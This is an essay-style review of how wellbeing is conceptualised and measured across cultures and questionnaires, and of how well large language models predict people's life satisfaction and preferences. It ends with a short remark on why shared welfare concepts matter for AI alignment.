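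English speakers therefore seem to use "a good life" to mean something broader than wellbeing that includes how a person treats others. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that judgements of happiness, doing well and a good life all depended far more on a person's state of mind than on external conditions. External conditions still had some effect on judgements of "doing well" and "a good life", but hardly any on judgements of "happy". So many Americans would probably call the woman with the unfaithful husband happy while doubting that she is doing well.

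Kneer and Haybron acknowledge that their results on morality may hold only for speakers of American English. Until someone repeats the experiments in other languages, translation could mislead researchers who compare definitions. If a language's usual translation of "happiness" works like the English phrase "a good life", its speakers will seem to have a moral concept of wellbeing when the question was actually about a different concept.

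### One concept or several

Researchers interpret these differences in two ways. *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies* argues that cultures share the same ingredients of wellbeing and differ mainly in how much weight they give each. *Psychological Traditionality and Modernity and Happiness* argues that a single definition may not fit everyone, because Chinese people often see happiness as a balance in which blessings and misfortunes turn into one another.

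Detailed comparisons of people's ideas of a good life mostly find shared ingredients across cultures. When Yukiko Uchida and Shinobu Kitayama asked American and Japanese students to list words they associated with happiness, and other students to sort them, the words fell into the same four groups in both countries: achievement, social harmony, detachment and social disruption. Disruption included the worry that one's happiness might disturb relations with others. Only 2% of the American words were less than desirable, compared with 30% of the Japanese ones. In Hitokoto and Uchida's data, interdependent happiness and self-esteem both predicted wellbeing in both countries, but interdependent happiness was the stronger predictor among Japanese students. In a later survey of working adults, it was the stronger predictor in the United States as well.

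Correlations cannot show whether good relationships cause wellbeing or are part of it. Two doctors who disagree about whether wine is good for the heart share a concept of health but differ about its causes. Hedonists and Aristotelians disagree more deeply, about what wellbeing is, but they still seem to be arguing about the same thing. Both use the word to mean whatever we want for a child for the child's own sake. A culture would have a different concept only if its people did not use that idea, or if they used the word translators chose for something else, such as praising someone's character or remarking on her luck.

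Kneer and Haybron's method could show whether people treat family as a cause of wellbeing or as part of it. Researchers could describe a cheerful, satisfied man who has broken with his family, and ask people in several languages whether he is doing well and whether they would wish his life on their own child. Japanese participants might doubt that such a man could be cheerful, but agree that he would be doing well if he were. In that case they would be treating family as a cause. If they accepted that he was cheerful and still pitied him, they would be treating family as part of wellbeing. They would need a concept of wellbeing to give either answer.

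## How independent the measures are of one another

Agreement between wellbeing questionnaires is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures. The same person usually answers all of the questionnaires, in the same mood and with the same answering habits, and these can make the results agree even if the questionnaires measure wellbeing poorly.

### What a further measure adds

Averaging several measures reduces error, because some errors are too high and others too low. If the errors are unrelated, the average of *n* equally accurate measures has 1/*n* of the error variance of a single measure. If each pair of errors correlates at ρ, the average has (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n* of it. The number of independent measures that would do equally well is therefore

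effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With four measures and ρ = 0.6, this is 4 ÷ 2.8, so the four carry the weight of about 1.4 independent ones.

| Correlation among errors (ρ) | 4 measures | 10 measures | 100 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If the measures correlate with one another at ρ, their effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many there are. When ρ is 0.6, a hundred questionnaires provide less information than two independent ones.

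The ρ in this formula is the correlation among errors, not scores. Two good thermometers in the same garden give nearly identical readings because both track the temperature, though their small errors may be unrelated. Two questionnaires could correlate at 0.6 even if both measured only how cheerful people felt that morning. Researchers therefore can't infer ρ from the correlations between scales alone. They need to identify possible sources of shared error or compare the scales with a measure that doesn't share those errors.

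### Answers that follow from the wording

*Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) introduces the semantic theory of survey response, which holds that answers to survey questions correlate largely because the questions overlap in meaning. The paper gives the example that anyone who agrees that today is Monday will agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. Similarly, someone who likes working at a company will probably also say that she does not want to leave it, so a correlation between "job satisfaction" and "intention to stay" may reflect little more than the meaning of the words.

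To test the theory, they used computer programs that estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning. One of these, latent semantic analysis, represents words by the texts in which they occur, and they trained it on newspapers, business magazines and press releases. It rates "doctors operate on patients" as close in meaning to "physicians do surgery", although the two share no words. In three Norwegian samples, of bank staff, government researchers and military employees, similarity of meaning, calculated without using anyone's answers, accounted for 47% to 79% of the variation in how strongly answers to questions about leadership and work correlated.

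Those figures slightly overstate the support for the theory. The programs could not distinguish a statement from its denial, so the researchers used leadership theory to decide which pairs of questions should correlate negatively. When they also specified in the model which scale each question belonged to, its predicted averages for pairs of scales matched the observed ones exactly, as they must when a model fits a separate constant to each pair. In a fourth sample, of 5,332 business students who took a personality test, the meaning of the questions accounted for only 0.4% of the variation.

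Newer language models do better on personality. They turn each sentence into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* (Ravenda, Preti and colleagues, 2025) compared these similarities with the answers of about a million people to a personality questionnaire and 39,775 people to a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. With the same model used for both questionnaires, the similarities between questions correlated with the observed correlations between their answers at 0.67 for personality and 0.77 for distress. For 95% of the distress questions, the question with the most closely correlated answers was among the three nearest in meaning.

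In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) made the most careful test of whether the wording of questions predicts how their answers correlate. They trained a model to predict correlations from the text of the questions, then tried it on 246 new questions that 387 Americans had answered. The questions came from many fields and included the PANAS words for feelings. The predicted correlations correlated with the real ones at 0.59 for single questions and 0.84 for whole scales. The model's predictions therefore accounted for about 71% of the variation in how strongly the scales correlate.

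*Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) reviews a decade of such results, including one study that covers wellbeing at work. It concludes that psychologists have often studied how people represent things in language and mistaken this for the things themselves. If this is right, a correlation between life satisfaction and purpose may show mainly that English speakers and their translators regard "satisfied" and "purposeful" as related descriptions of a life.

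### Words that record facts about people

Language models learn from what people write, and people write about the world. "Fire" and "smoke" appear together in texts because fires produce smoke. Similarly, a model may place loneliness close to sadness because lonely people are often sad and say so. Ravenda and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that language may hold shared knowledge about psychology and that both explanations could be partly true.

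An example in the 2024 review supports this reply better than it supports the review's own argument. Arnulf and colleagues show that latent semantic analysis rates "The lawn is wet" as closer to "It is raining" (0.80) than to "The sun is shining" (0.44), and they treat this as a case where meaning predicts the data. But the link between rain and wet lawns is a fact about weather, not a matter of definition, and the program picked it up from texts whose writers knew it.

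Training makes the predictions even harder to attribute to meaning. Before Hommel and Arslan adapted their model, its accuracy was 0.33 for questions and 0.50 for scales. They first trained it to recognise contradictions and then on 74,339 correlations from real surveys, partly to teach it how personality is structured. In the reviews published with Vuorre (2025), in *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items*, Zak Hussain objected that even the original model might use information other than meaning, such as which questions tend to appear together online. Hommel and Arslan then searched the model's training texts and concluded that this did not explain their results.

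The choice of model also affects the result. *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires* (Kainz, Labek and Viviani, 2026) compared the scales of two personality questionnaires that 502 German speakers had answered. Similarity in meaning accounted for between almost none and 37% of the variation in correlations, depending on which of twelve models was used to rate the similarity and whether the questions were in German or English. The low estimates may come from models that measure meaning poorly, and the high ones may reflect more than meaning.

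To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where the explanations predict different results. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) review several in *semanticfa*. In a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms, insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording, presumably because they occur together in the body but are described differently. In a study of character strengths with 31,697 respondents, about half of the factor models that failed to fit the meanings of the questions still fitted the answers. Opposites are a simpler case. One widely used model rates "I am the life of the party" as slightly closer to "I keep in the background" than to "I make friends easily", but people who agree with the first tend to reject the second.

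The Japanese study also found a general factor in both the wording and the answers, with almost identical loadings. This is weak evidence that a general factor of wellbeing comes from wording too, because these models rate nearly every pair of sentences as somewhat similar. A factor on which everything loads will therefore appear whatever the questions are about.

Correlations between wellbeing measures vary by country, which suggests that the meaning of the questions does not fully determine them. Answers to the 12 flourishing questions in the Global Flourishing Study were far more closely correlated in Hong Kong than in Egypt, and feelings predict life satisfaction better in individualist countries than in collectivist ones. Translation errors seem unlikely to explain differences this large, but differences in how people tend to answer survey questions might.

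Even so, ignoring wording can produce misleading results. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026), a study of how well programs can detect symptoms of depression and trauma from what people say, simulated people whose speech contained no information about their symptoms. The usual analysis still produced scores whose structure correlated at 0.47 with that of the true symptoms, because the wording of the questions alone resembled that structure. Correcting for wording reduced the correlation to 0.01.

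The semantic objection is strongest as a point about how many separate pieces of evidence there are. Five paraphrases of "I am satisfied with my life" count as one piece of evidence. The objection is a weaker reason to dismiss that evidence, since the meaning of the questions does not determine whether a particular woman answers 2 or 6, as the 2024 review accepts. She may choose 2 because her life is going badly. Her later answers can follow from the first because the questions have similar meanings, but that does not make the first answer wrong.

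### Habits of answering

People also differ in acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a statement says. Someone with this tendency might give a 7 to both "I like how my life is going" and "If I could live my life over, I would change many things", which are in the life satisfaction scale that Margolis and colleagues used. The second statement is scored in reverse, so the 7 becomes a 1 and the two answers average to the midpoint. Their scale of feelings also mixes pleasant and unpleasant words, so acquiescence can't explain much of the correlation of 0.79 between the two scales. It could still affect the many scales whose statements are all scored in the same direction.

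Reversed statements do not correct for extreme answering. On seven-point scales, one of two equally contented women might tick 5 for every good thing and 3 for every bad one, while the other ticks 7 and 1. After the bad items are reverse-scored, the first woman scores 5 on every scale and the second scores 7. Because most people place themselves above the midpoint, this habit raises most extreme answerers' scores on all the scales at once, which makes the scales correlate more closely.

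Passing mood could also produce agreement between scales. In *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned fewer than 100 people on sunny or rainy days, and those called on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives. The difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather before asking about satisfaction. The study became a standard reason to distrust reports of life satisfaction. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013), by Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless, used answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the weather. Mood still adds some error, but it seems unlikely to produce most of the agreement between scales.

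The wish to look good is a more plausible explanation for why wellbeing measures correlate with one another. Margolis and colleagues gave two of their samples a questionnaire meant to detect this wish, with statements such as "I always know why I like things". After correction for unreliability, its scores correlated at 0.49 with hedonic wellbeing, 0.48 with eudaimonia and 0.42 with life satisfaction, but only 0.25 with the scale of wealth, beauty, sex and status. Margolis and colleagues suggest that this last correlation was lower because people may have thought it boastful to call themselves rich and beautiful.

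These correlations are as large as many that researchers treat as findings about wellbeing. They would reflect bias if people who exaggerate their self-knowledge also exaggerate their happiness. But someone who says she is very confident of her judgements may be describing herself accurately, and confident people may really be happier. In that case the questionnaire has measured part of what makes her life go well, and adjusting wellbeing scores for it would remove some real differences in wellbeing along with the bias.

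Even the most pessimistic reading leaves a good deal of agreement. If everything the desirability questionnaire measures were bias, the right figure would be the partial correlation, with desirability held constant. For hedonic wellbeing and eudaimonia, the correlation would fall from 0.62 to

(0.62 − 0.49 × 0.48) ÷ √((1 − 0.49²) × (1 − 0.48²)) ≈ 0.50

The correlation between hedonic wellbeing and life satisfaction would fall from 0.79 to about 0.74. Adjusting for any desire to look good that the questionnaire missed could lower it further.

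Other people's ratings can help show whether social desirability scores reflect bias or substance. If the scores reflect exaggeration, correcting for them should bring people's descriptions of themselves closer to their spouses' descriptions of them. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa tried this in *Social Desirability Scales: More Substance Than Style* (1983). The corrections did not improve agreement and mostly reduced it, which suggests that the scores reflected something the spouses could see too. Spouses may share a flattering view of each other, but that would not explain why agreement fell.

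### Scales with common ancestors

Measures can also agree because one is based on another. Ed Diener helped write the SWLS, the SPANE and the scale of feelings that Margolis and colleagues adapted. Their own team developed their other four main measures. But shared authorship doesn't always raise correlations. The team's eudaimonia scale correlates less strongly with its life satisfaction scale than Ryff's questionnaire does.

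Validation creates a stronger link between measures. To publish a new wellbeing scale as valid, a psychologist usually has to show that it correlates with an established one, often the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS). Hitokoto and Uchida's Japanese scale passed this kind of check. Psychologists probably rewrite scales that fail it. Published scales therefore agree partly because validation filters out the ones that don't. Scales that agree too closely may also go unpublished, because reviewers would call them redundant.

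The 2024 review argues that such conventions shape psychology generally. It cites an analysis of 1,565 studies in which the share of variance explained has averaged 42% every year since 1956. It links this to a rule of thumb that questions should load at 0.70 or more on their own factor and 0.30 or less on the others, since 0.30 ÷ 0.70 is close to 0.42. The arithmetic isn't convincing, because a ratio of loadings is not a share of variance, but it is plausible that researchers filter questions this way.

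A scale keeps its structure when it is translated. In one study described in the review, people from China, Pakistan, India, Germany, Norway and English-speaking countries rated statements about leadership, and half of the non-native English speakers answered in English. Similarities calculated from the English text predicted the answers in every group, though slightly less well for translated versions. The researchers found no pattern they could attribute to culture and thought imprecise translation explained the difference.

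The SWLS versions in 40 languages are translations of the same scale, so finding that one factor underlies all of them is closer to one result that holds across translations than to 40 separate results. Measures with a shared origin can still disagree, though. Gallup collected the data for both the World Poll and the Global Flourishing Study, but the order of countries by the World Poll's ladder scores is almost unrelated to their order by the Global Flourishing Study's flourishing scores.

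### Evidence from outside the questionnaire

The best way to find out what questionnaires share besides wellbeing is to compare them with measures that do not depend on the person's own ratings. A scale can agree well with other questionnaires but poorly with these measures. Liu (2026), whose article *What are we really measuring?* promotes a rival approach to measurement, gives the example of a questionnaire on how readily people avoid their own emotions. It correlates highly with other questionnaires about distress but only modestly with avoidance in people's behaviour.

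Economists have compared people's ratings of their own wellbeing with conditions that nobody has to rate. Andrew Oswald and Stephen Wu (2010), in *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being*, used the life satisfaction answers of 1.3 million Americans to calculate how satisfied people were in each state, after adjusting for income and other characteristics. They compared this with a quality-of-life index that other economists had built from data on sunshine, crime, air quality, commuting times and other conditions. The index was weighted using wages and housing costs, on the theory that people accept lower pay and higher rents to live somewhere pleasant. The two rankings correlated at 0.6.

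This evidence is unusually independent because residents' moods and the way they read survey questions do not affect how a state's sunshine and house prices are measured. But like the correlation between the Human Development Index and the ladder, it is based on averages and provides little information about individuals.

Individuals' ratings can be tested against their later behaviour. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for up to four decades, with about 700,000 observations. People who gave lower ratings to their jobs, homes, relationships or health were more likely to later change jobs, move house, separate or go into hospital. Each step down the scale went with a roughly similar increase in those chances. A single rating predicted these actions better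 than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person.

Similar wording cannot explain this result, because resigning is an action, not an answer to another question. The study is stronger evidence that the ratings carry information than that different kinds of wellbeing occur together, since someone who leaves a bad job may have been unhappy, bored or lacking purpose. Its results are also probabilities of particular events, which are hard to convert into a correlation comparable with those between questionnaires.

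Physiological measures show weaker links. Andrew Steptoe, Jane Wardle and Michael Marmot asked 216 middle-aged people in London how happy they felt at many points during a working day, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. *Positive affect and health-related neuroendocrine, cardiovascular, and inflammatory processes* (2005) reports that cortisol differed by about a third between the happiest and least happy fifths. If happiness is normally distributed, the averages of those two groups are 2.8 standard deviations apart in happiness. If the standard deviation of cortisol were half its average level, the correlation would then be only about 0.2. Cortisol also responds to sleep, illness and exercise, so it could never be a good measure of wellbeing by itself, but it is useful here because it doesn't depend on words.

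Geneticists test whether the same genes influence different kinds of wellbeing. They estimate how each of millions of common DNA differences relates to two traits, then calculate how closely the two sets of effects match, a measure called the genetic correlation. Bart Baselmans and Meike Bartels did this with British data in *A genetic perspective on the relationship between eudaimonic and hedonic well-being* (2018). People's answers about how happy they were and how meaningful they found their lives correlated at 0.53, but the genetic correlation was 0.78.

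Baselmans and colleagues (2019) combined life satisfaction, positive affect, neuroticism and depressive symptoms in *Multivariate genome-wide analyses of the well-being spectrum*, and found 304 independent genetic signals. A companion study the same year, *A Genetic Investigation of the Well-Being Spectrum*, reported that a combined measure of wellbeing, neuroticism and depression had a genetic correlation of −0.79 with loneliness and 0.64 with self-rated health. Two closely related factors, one for the positive traits and one for the negative, fitted the data better than a single factor.

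Genetic correlations are higher than most correlations between questionnaires partly because random error in the answers does not lower them. If the questions about happiness and meaning each had a reliability of 0.68, Spearman's correction would also raise a correlation of 0.53 between them to 0.78. A bad mood on the day cannot produce a genetic correlation either. But the method still relies on self-ratings, so if genes influence how readily people give high ratings, that tendency will appear as genetic overlap between happiness and meaning. Common DNA differences also account for only a small part of the variation in either answer, so the two traits could share most of their genetic influences and still diverge because of people's circumstances.

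Friends and relatives offer the most direct comparison with the questionnaires because they can rate the same person on the same qualities. In *Self-Informant Agreement in Well-Being Ratings*, Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack (2009) combined 44 samples totaling 8,897 people. Self-ratings of wellbeing correlated at 0.42 on average with ratings by others. Agreement was higher for life satisfaction and happiness than for positive or negative affect, and higher when several people rated the same person.

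Such ratings can also show whether different measures are worth keeping separate. Richard Lucas, Ed Diener and Eunkook Suh used them alongside repeated questionnaires in *Discriminant Validity of Well-Being Measures* (1996) and found that life satisfaction could be distinguished from positive and negative affect. Other evidence suggests that some measures overlap. Margolis and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which general happiness and Ryff's psychological wellbeing had similar relationships with people's reputations, social behaviour and clinicians' judgements of their personalities.

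| What researchers compared | Source of the second measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SWLS and Cantril ladder | Same person's answers | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| Hedonic wellbeing and eudaimonia, corrected for error | Same person's answers | 0.62 |
| Happiness and meaning | Same person's answers | 0.53 |
| Happiness and meaning, genetic correlation | DNA and self-ratings | 0.78 |
| Own rating and a friend's or relative's | Another person | 0.42 |
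| State satisfaction and quality of life index | Local conditions and prices | 0.6, between averages |

The first and fifth rows allow a rough estimate of how much error questionnaires share. Suppose that friends and relatives judge a person's wellbeing as accurately as she does, and that their errors are unrelated to hers. The correlation of 0.42 between their ratings and hers is then the share of a score's variance that reflects wellbeing. Two of her own ratings correlate at about 0.64, so they share a further 0.22 that comes from her way of answering, and the remaining 0.36 is specific to each scale. Shared error is therefore 0.22 of a total error of 0.58, so ρ is about 0.38. On these assumptions, four questionnaires are equivalent to about 1.9 independent measures.

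These assumptions could make the estimate too low or too high. Friends cannot see everything, and if they judge somewhat less accurately than the person herself, ρ might be nearer 0.29 and the four questionnaires worth about 2.1 independent measures. But friends may also repeat what she tells them or be misled by her cheerful manner, as the questionnaires may be. If 0.10 of the 0.42 came from that, the four would be worth about 1.7. By the middle estimate, a fifth questionnaire would add only about 0.1 to the effective number of measures, whereas one friend's rating would add 1.

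## What language models recover about human wellbeing

If any close observer of human lives would arrive at the concept of welfare, a non-human observer should too. Large language models are an obvious way to test this, since they have no bodies or families and learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. Researchers can test what the models have learned about people's lives by asking them to predict how satisfied particular people are with their lives.

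This is only a partial test, because people wrote nearly everything the models learn from. The training text includes diaries, novels, obituaries and the wellbeing literature itself. A model that links unemployment to dissatisfaction may have learned this from thousands of accounts of losing a job, or from papers that report the finding. Either way, the model partly repeats what people have said about their own lives, as a friend does when rating someone's happiness.

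A model's failure to predict wellbeing would therefore be more informative than its success. If a model had been trained on all this and still could not predict who is likely to be satisfied, the concept would look hard to learn. Equally good predictions would be more impressive from a learner that had never read about wellbeing. Researchers could approximate that case by removing psychology from the training text, or by testing models on unpublished results.

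### Predictions for 64 countries

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, sampled 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey's seventh round. They turned each person's answers to up to 46 questions into a short profile. A profile might describe a Brazilian woman aged 25 to 34 who finished secondary school, works full time, is in good health and rates her freedom at 7 out of 10. Four models then predicted each person's life satisfaction: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These were mostly small models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models are far more capable.

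*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), a preprint, compared the models with an ordinary regression fitted to 80% of the sample, and tested every method on the other 20%. The regression's average error was 1.37 points, while the models' ranged from 1.57 for Llama and GPT to 1.80 for Gemma. The real answers had a standard deviation of 2.28, so if they were normally distributed, guessing the average of 7.0 for everyone would give an error of about 1.8. The best models were therefore somewhat better than this guess, but Gemma was no better, partly because its predictions averaged a full point too low.

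The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to the satisfaction scores of other people in the same survey, while the models were given none. The prompts also used a scale from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have added a little error. The comparison is a good reason not to replace surveys with these models, but it is a less direct measure of what they had learned about wellbeing.

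Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression on the models' predictions as on the real answers to see how much weight the models gave each circumstance. The predictions had the right direction for many effects but often the wrong size. They overstated the harm of unemployment and poor health, and understated the importance of income and of feeling free. All the models except Claude predicted that satisfaction rises steeply with education, although education makes little difference once income and other circumstances are held constant. The researchers suggest that these predictions reflect public discussion, which treats education as a mark of success. Educated people also tend to be richer, so a model that attributed some of the effect of income to education would overestimate the effect of education and underestimate that of income.

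The models also missed most of the differences between countries. With everything else in the profiles held constant, real satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models mostly predicted levels within half a point of the American one, and Llama within 0.2, although every profile named the country. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were much more satisfied than similar Americans, but the models predicted that they would be equally or less satisfied.

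Some of the differences the models missed may reflect how people answer surveys rather than their wellbeing. Latin Americans, for example, may give high marks more readily. Iraq had one of the lowest adjusted scores, but its data look odd. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports that many Iraqis in the same survey round have nearly identical figures for income and satisfaction.

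Prediction errors were larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and lower scores on the Human Development Index. In less developed countries, satisfaction rose faster with income, but the models predicted almost the same slope everywhere. Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame the larger errors on training text that comes mainly from rich, connected countries. Powdthavee and Geiger found a similar pattern in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), where internet access accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model. But satisfaction may also vary more within poorer countries, which would make people there harder to predict by any method. Comparing the models' errors with those of regression in each country would help separate the two explanations.

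### Dinosaurs, unicorns and one sentence about Africa

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were generalising from similar wording, so they tested the models on circumstances nobody could have written about truthfully. They put fake research papers in the prompt reporting, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with their lives and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then added one of seven statements to each profile. Two came from the papers, and the other five formed a series between those two, such as hearing messages from mythical beings and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

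The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually along the series, although the researchers reasoned that a model should change its predictions only for the two statements it had read about. Claude's predictions shifted much less, and the shift was not statistically significant. When the fake papers reversed the two effects, the pattern reversed too. Papers about unrelated inventions produced no such pattern.

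The experiment shows that the models extend a finding to things described in similar terms. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on linguistic associations and not on conceptual understanding, but a sensible person would generalize in the same way. Someone told that dinosaurs make bad companions might expect the same of dragons. The program that ordered the seven statements also measures similarity of meaning as well as wording. A better test would use statements with similar wording but different meanings. For example, "She has just left a violent husband" and "a loving husband has just left her" use similar words, but a model that understood them should predict quite different effects on her life.

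One of the largest errors was Claude's prediction that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied with their lives as similar Americans, or more so. The researchers also tried to correct this error by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that average life satisfaction tends to be lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in many other regions. Claude's predictions for all four countries then fell below the American level but were still higher than the real scores. Its predictions for Latin America and elsewhere also changed, although the sentence did not mention those places.

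Claude's training data almost certainly included this fact, since it appears in every World Happiness Report. Its original error was therefore probably a failure to use that information, and not simply a gap in the data. The correction was also crude, because a regional average can lower every Ethiopian's predicted score without helping to identify which Ethiopians are satisfied.

### Tests of newer models

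Powdthavee ran a similar test in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries. The table compares the models' predictions with people's real answers. The first column shows how many points satisfaction rises with each step up a ten-step income scale. The second shows the average standard deviation of satisfaction among people on the same step.

| Source | Rise per income step | Spread within a step |
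|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.22 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.24 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.26 | 0.86 |

The older models underweighted income, while the newer ones slightly overweight it. That may be an improvement, but the two studies measured different things. The earlier study held other circumstances constant, while the newer slopes include everything that tends to come with a higher income. The newer profiles also left out people's ratings of their own health.

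All six models made people look more alike than they are, by 24% to 60%. The prompt partly explains this, because it asked for the answer each person would most likely give. If 100 people have the same profile and their answers range from 3 to 10, with 8 the most common, the right response to that prompt is 8 for all of them. Ordinary regression also narrows the spread of answers.

The models did reproduce where people differ most. In the survey, the spread was 45% above average on the lowest income step and 15% below average on the seventh, compared with 58% and 17% for Claude. The pattern hardly changed when Powdthavee removed income from Claude's profiles, so Claude must have been using other details, such as education or hardship.

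The models matched the real data less closely for individual countries. The spread narrows more steeply with income in some countries than in others, and the predicted rankings of countries by steepness correlated with the real ones at 0.54 to 0.80. Powdthavee does not report average errors, so the study cannot show whether newer models predict individuals more accurately than the 2025 ones did. Three of the models ran with their reasoning switched off and might do better with it on.

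*When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark from July 2026, suggests that predicting individuals in unfamiliar places remains difficult for language models. Four models predicted answers to an American social survey and to the World Values Survey. The best model matched a simple prediction from people's demographics on the American survey, but all four fell 14 to 22 percentage points short of the demographic prediction on the World Values Survey when asked for a single answer. These questions were mainly about values, so the results are only indirect evidence about wellbeing.

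### Which traits go together

Models do much better at working out how people's traits are related. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models 816 Chinese adults' answers to 20 questions about the Big Five personality traits, then had the models answer nine other questionnaires as each person. The correlations in the models' answers closely matched those in the people's real answers. A straight line accounted for nearly nine tenths of the variation among the correlations (R² above 0.88, or above 0.89 in the preprint). A prediction based only on similarity of meaning reached an R² of 0.52.

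The nine questionnaires cover stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, risk perception and people's sense of the future. None measures life satisfaction or wellbeing directly, though stress and anxiety overlap with negative affect, and several of the others may help people to live well. The study is therefore evidence that models can reconstruct relations among psychological traits. This probably extends to wellbeing scales, but the study does not show that it does.

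The models also exaggerated the correlations. Gemini 2.5 did so by a factor of 1.42, so two traits that correlated at 0.30 in people would correlate at about 0.43 in its answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that models filter out the noise in human answers and produce an idealised version of personality. But some exaggeration is expected whenever several scores are predicted from the same few facts. If a program predicted both stress and anxiety from neuroticism alone, the two predictions would correlate perfectly, whatever the real correlation. Ordinary regression also exaggerated the correlations in this study, by a factor of up to 1.55 in a test that added noise to its predictions.

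Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, found much the same with 64 opinions held by 376 Americans. GPT-4o's estimates of how the opinions correlate were too extreme, but they correlated at 0.77 with the actual correlations. The figure was still 0.72 for pairs of opinions with dissimilar wording, so the model was not just matching words. However, its training text may have stated some of these associations, for example that Americans who favour gun control also tend to worry about the climate.

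### General patterns and particular people

The most direct test of whether models merely repeat published findings is *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). About 2,900 Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described people's work, families, hobbies and deaths, and the researchers varied details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4 made the same choices before the human results were published.

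People's choices correlated at 0.33 with the model's, or 0.36 if the model reasoned first, but at only 0.22 with each other's. The model can match individuals better than they match each other because it gave much the same answer each time and roughly followed the majority, while individuals have unusual tastes and change their minds. People chose the same story only 74% of the time when asked again four weeks later. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the life most people prefer in 86% to 92% of pairs. Even a model that always picked that life would correlate with individual choices at only about 0.39.

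When the model answered without reasoning, it favoured whichever story came second, an effect about five times as strong as people's preference for the first. When it reasoned, it gave much more weight to a longer life, relative to income, than people did. Smaller models did worse, including GPT-4o mini, one of the four models in the 64-country study.

The gap between general patterns and particular people also appears in work on personality and mental health. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a specialised model trained on human questionnaires, writing and experiments. Chiron's estimates of traits such as anxiety and extraversion correlated with people's own reports at 0.39, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for leading general models. The table below gives each study's results as correlations.

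| Study and model | General pattern | Match with the pattern | Match with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 | How traits correlate | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Ye and colleagues, Chiron | How traits correlate | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Abdel Haq and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without reasoning | Average value placed on 28 life stories | 0.92 | 0.33 |

These results are consistent with the large errors in the 64-country study because estimating how strongly anxiety and stress are correlated is a different task from predicting how stressed a particular person is. Correlations also ignore overall levels, so a model could estimate this one exactly and still be wrong about the stress of everyone in a country. General patterns are easier to recover because individual peculiarities cancel out over hundreds of people and because writers often describe the same patterns. A person's satisfaction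 also depends on things her profile leaves out, such as her temperament or a recent bereavement, which is why even a regression fitted to the survey's own data was wrong by 1.37 points on average.

Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, sex and family situation, and then also their attitudes to money, work and risk, but its predictions hardly improved. The model had learned what Americans typically want from life, but not how to tell one American's wishes from another's. It could not have copied the typical preferences from the study's results, which were unpublished, but its training text contains a vast number of Americans' opinions about which lives are enviable.

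## From agreement among measures to a concept that different learners would share

Language models have learned a lot about which lives people enjoy and prefer, but they learned it from text that people wrote. A stronger claim is that almost any capable learner would form the concept of welfare by studying human beings, even if its body and history were nothing like ours. A learner here is any system, human or artificial, that forms concepts from data.

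The claim bears on whether an AI system's concern for us would track our welfare. *Convergence of abstractions* points out that human values depend on human concepts, so an AI that serves those values probably needs fairly precise versions of the same concepts. People share some concepts, such as "cat" and "pain", but disagree about how to apply others, such as "freedom". If welfare is a shared concept like "cat", designers can hope that a capable system will already have it, but if its application is disputed like that of "freedom", a system might promote what it classes as people's welfare while their lives get worse.

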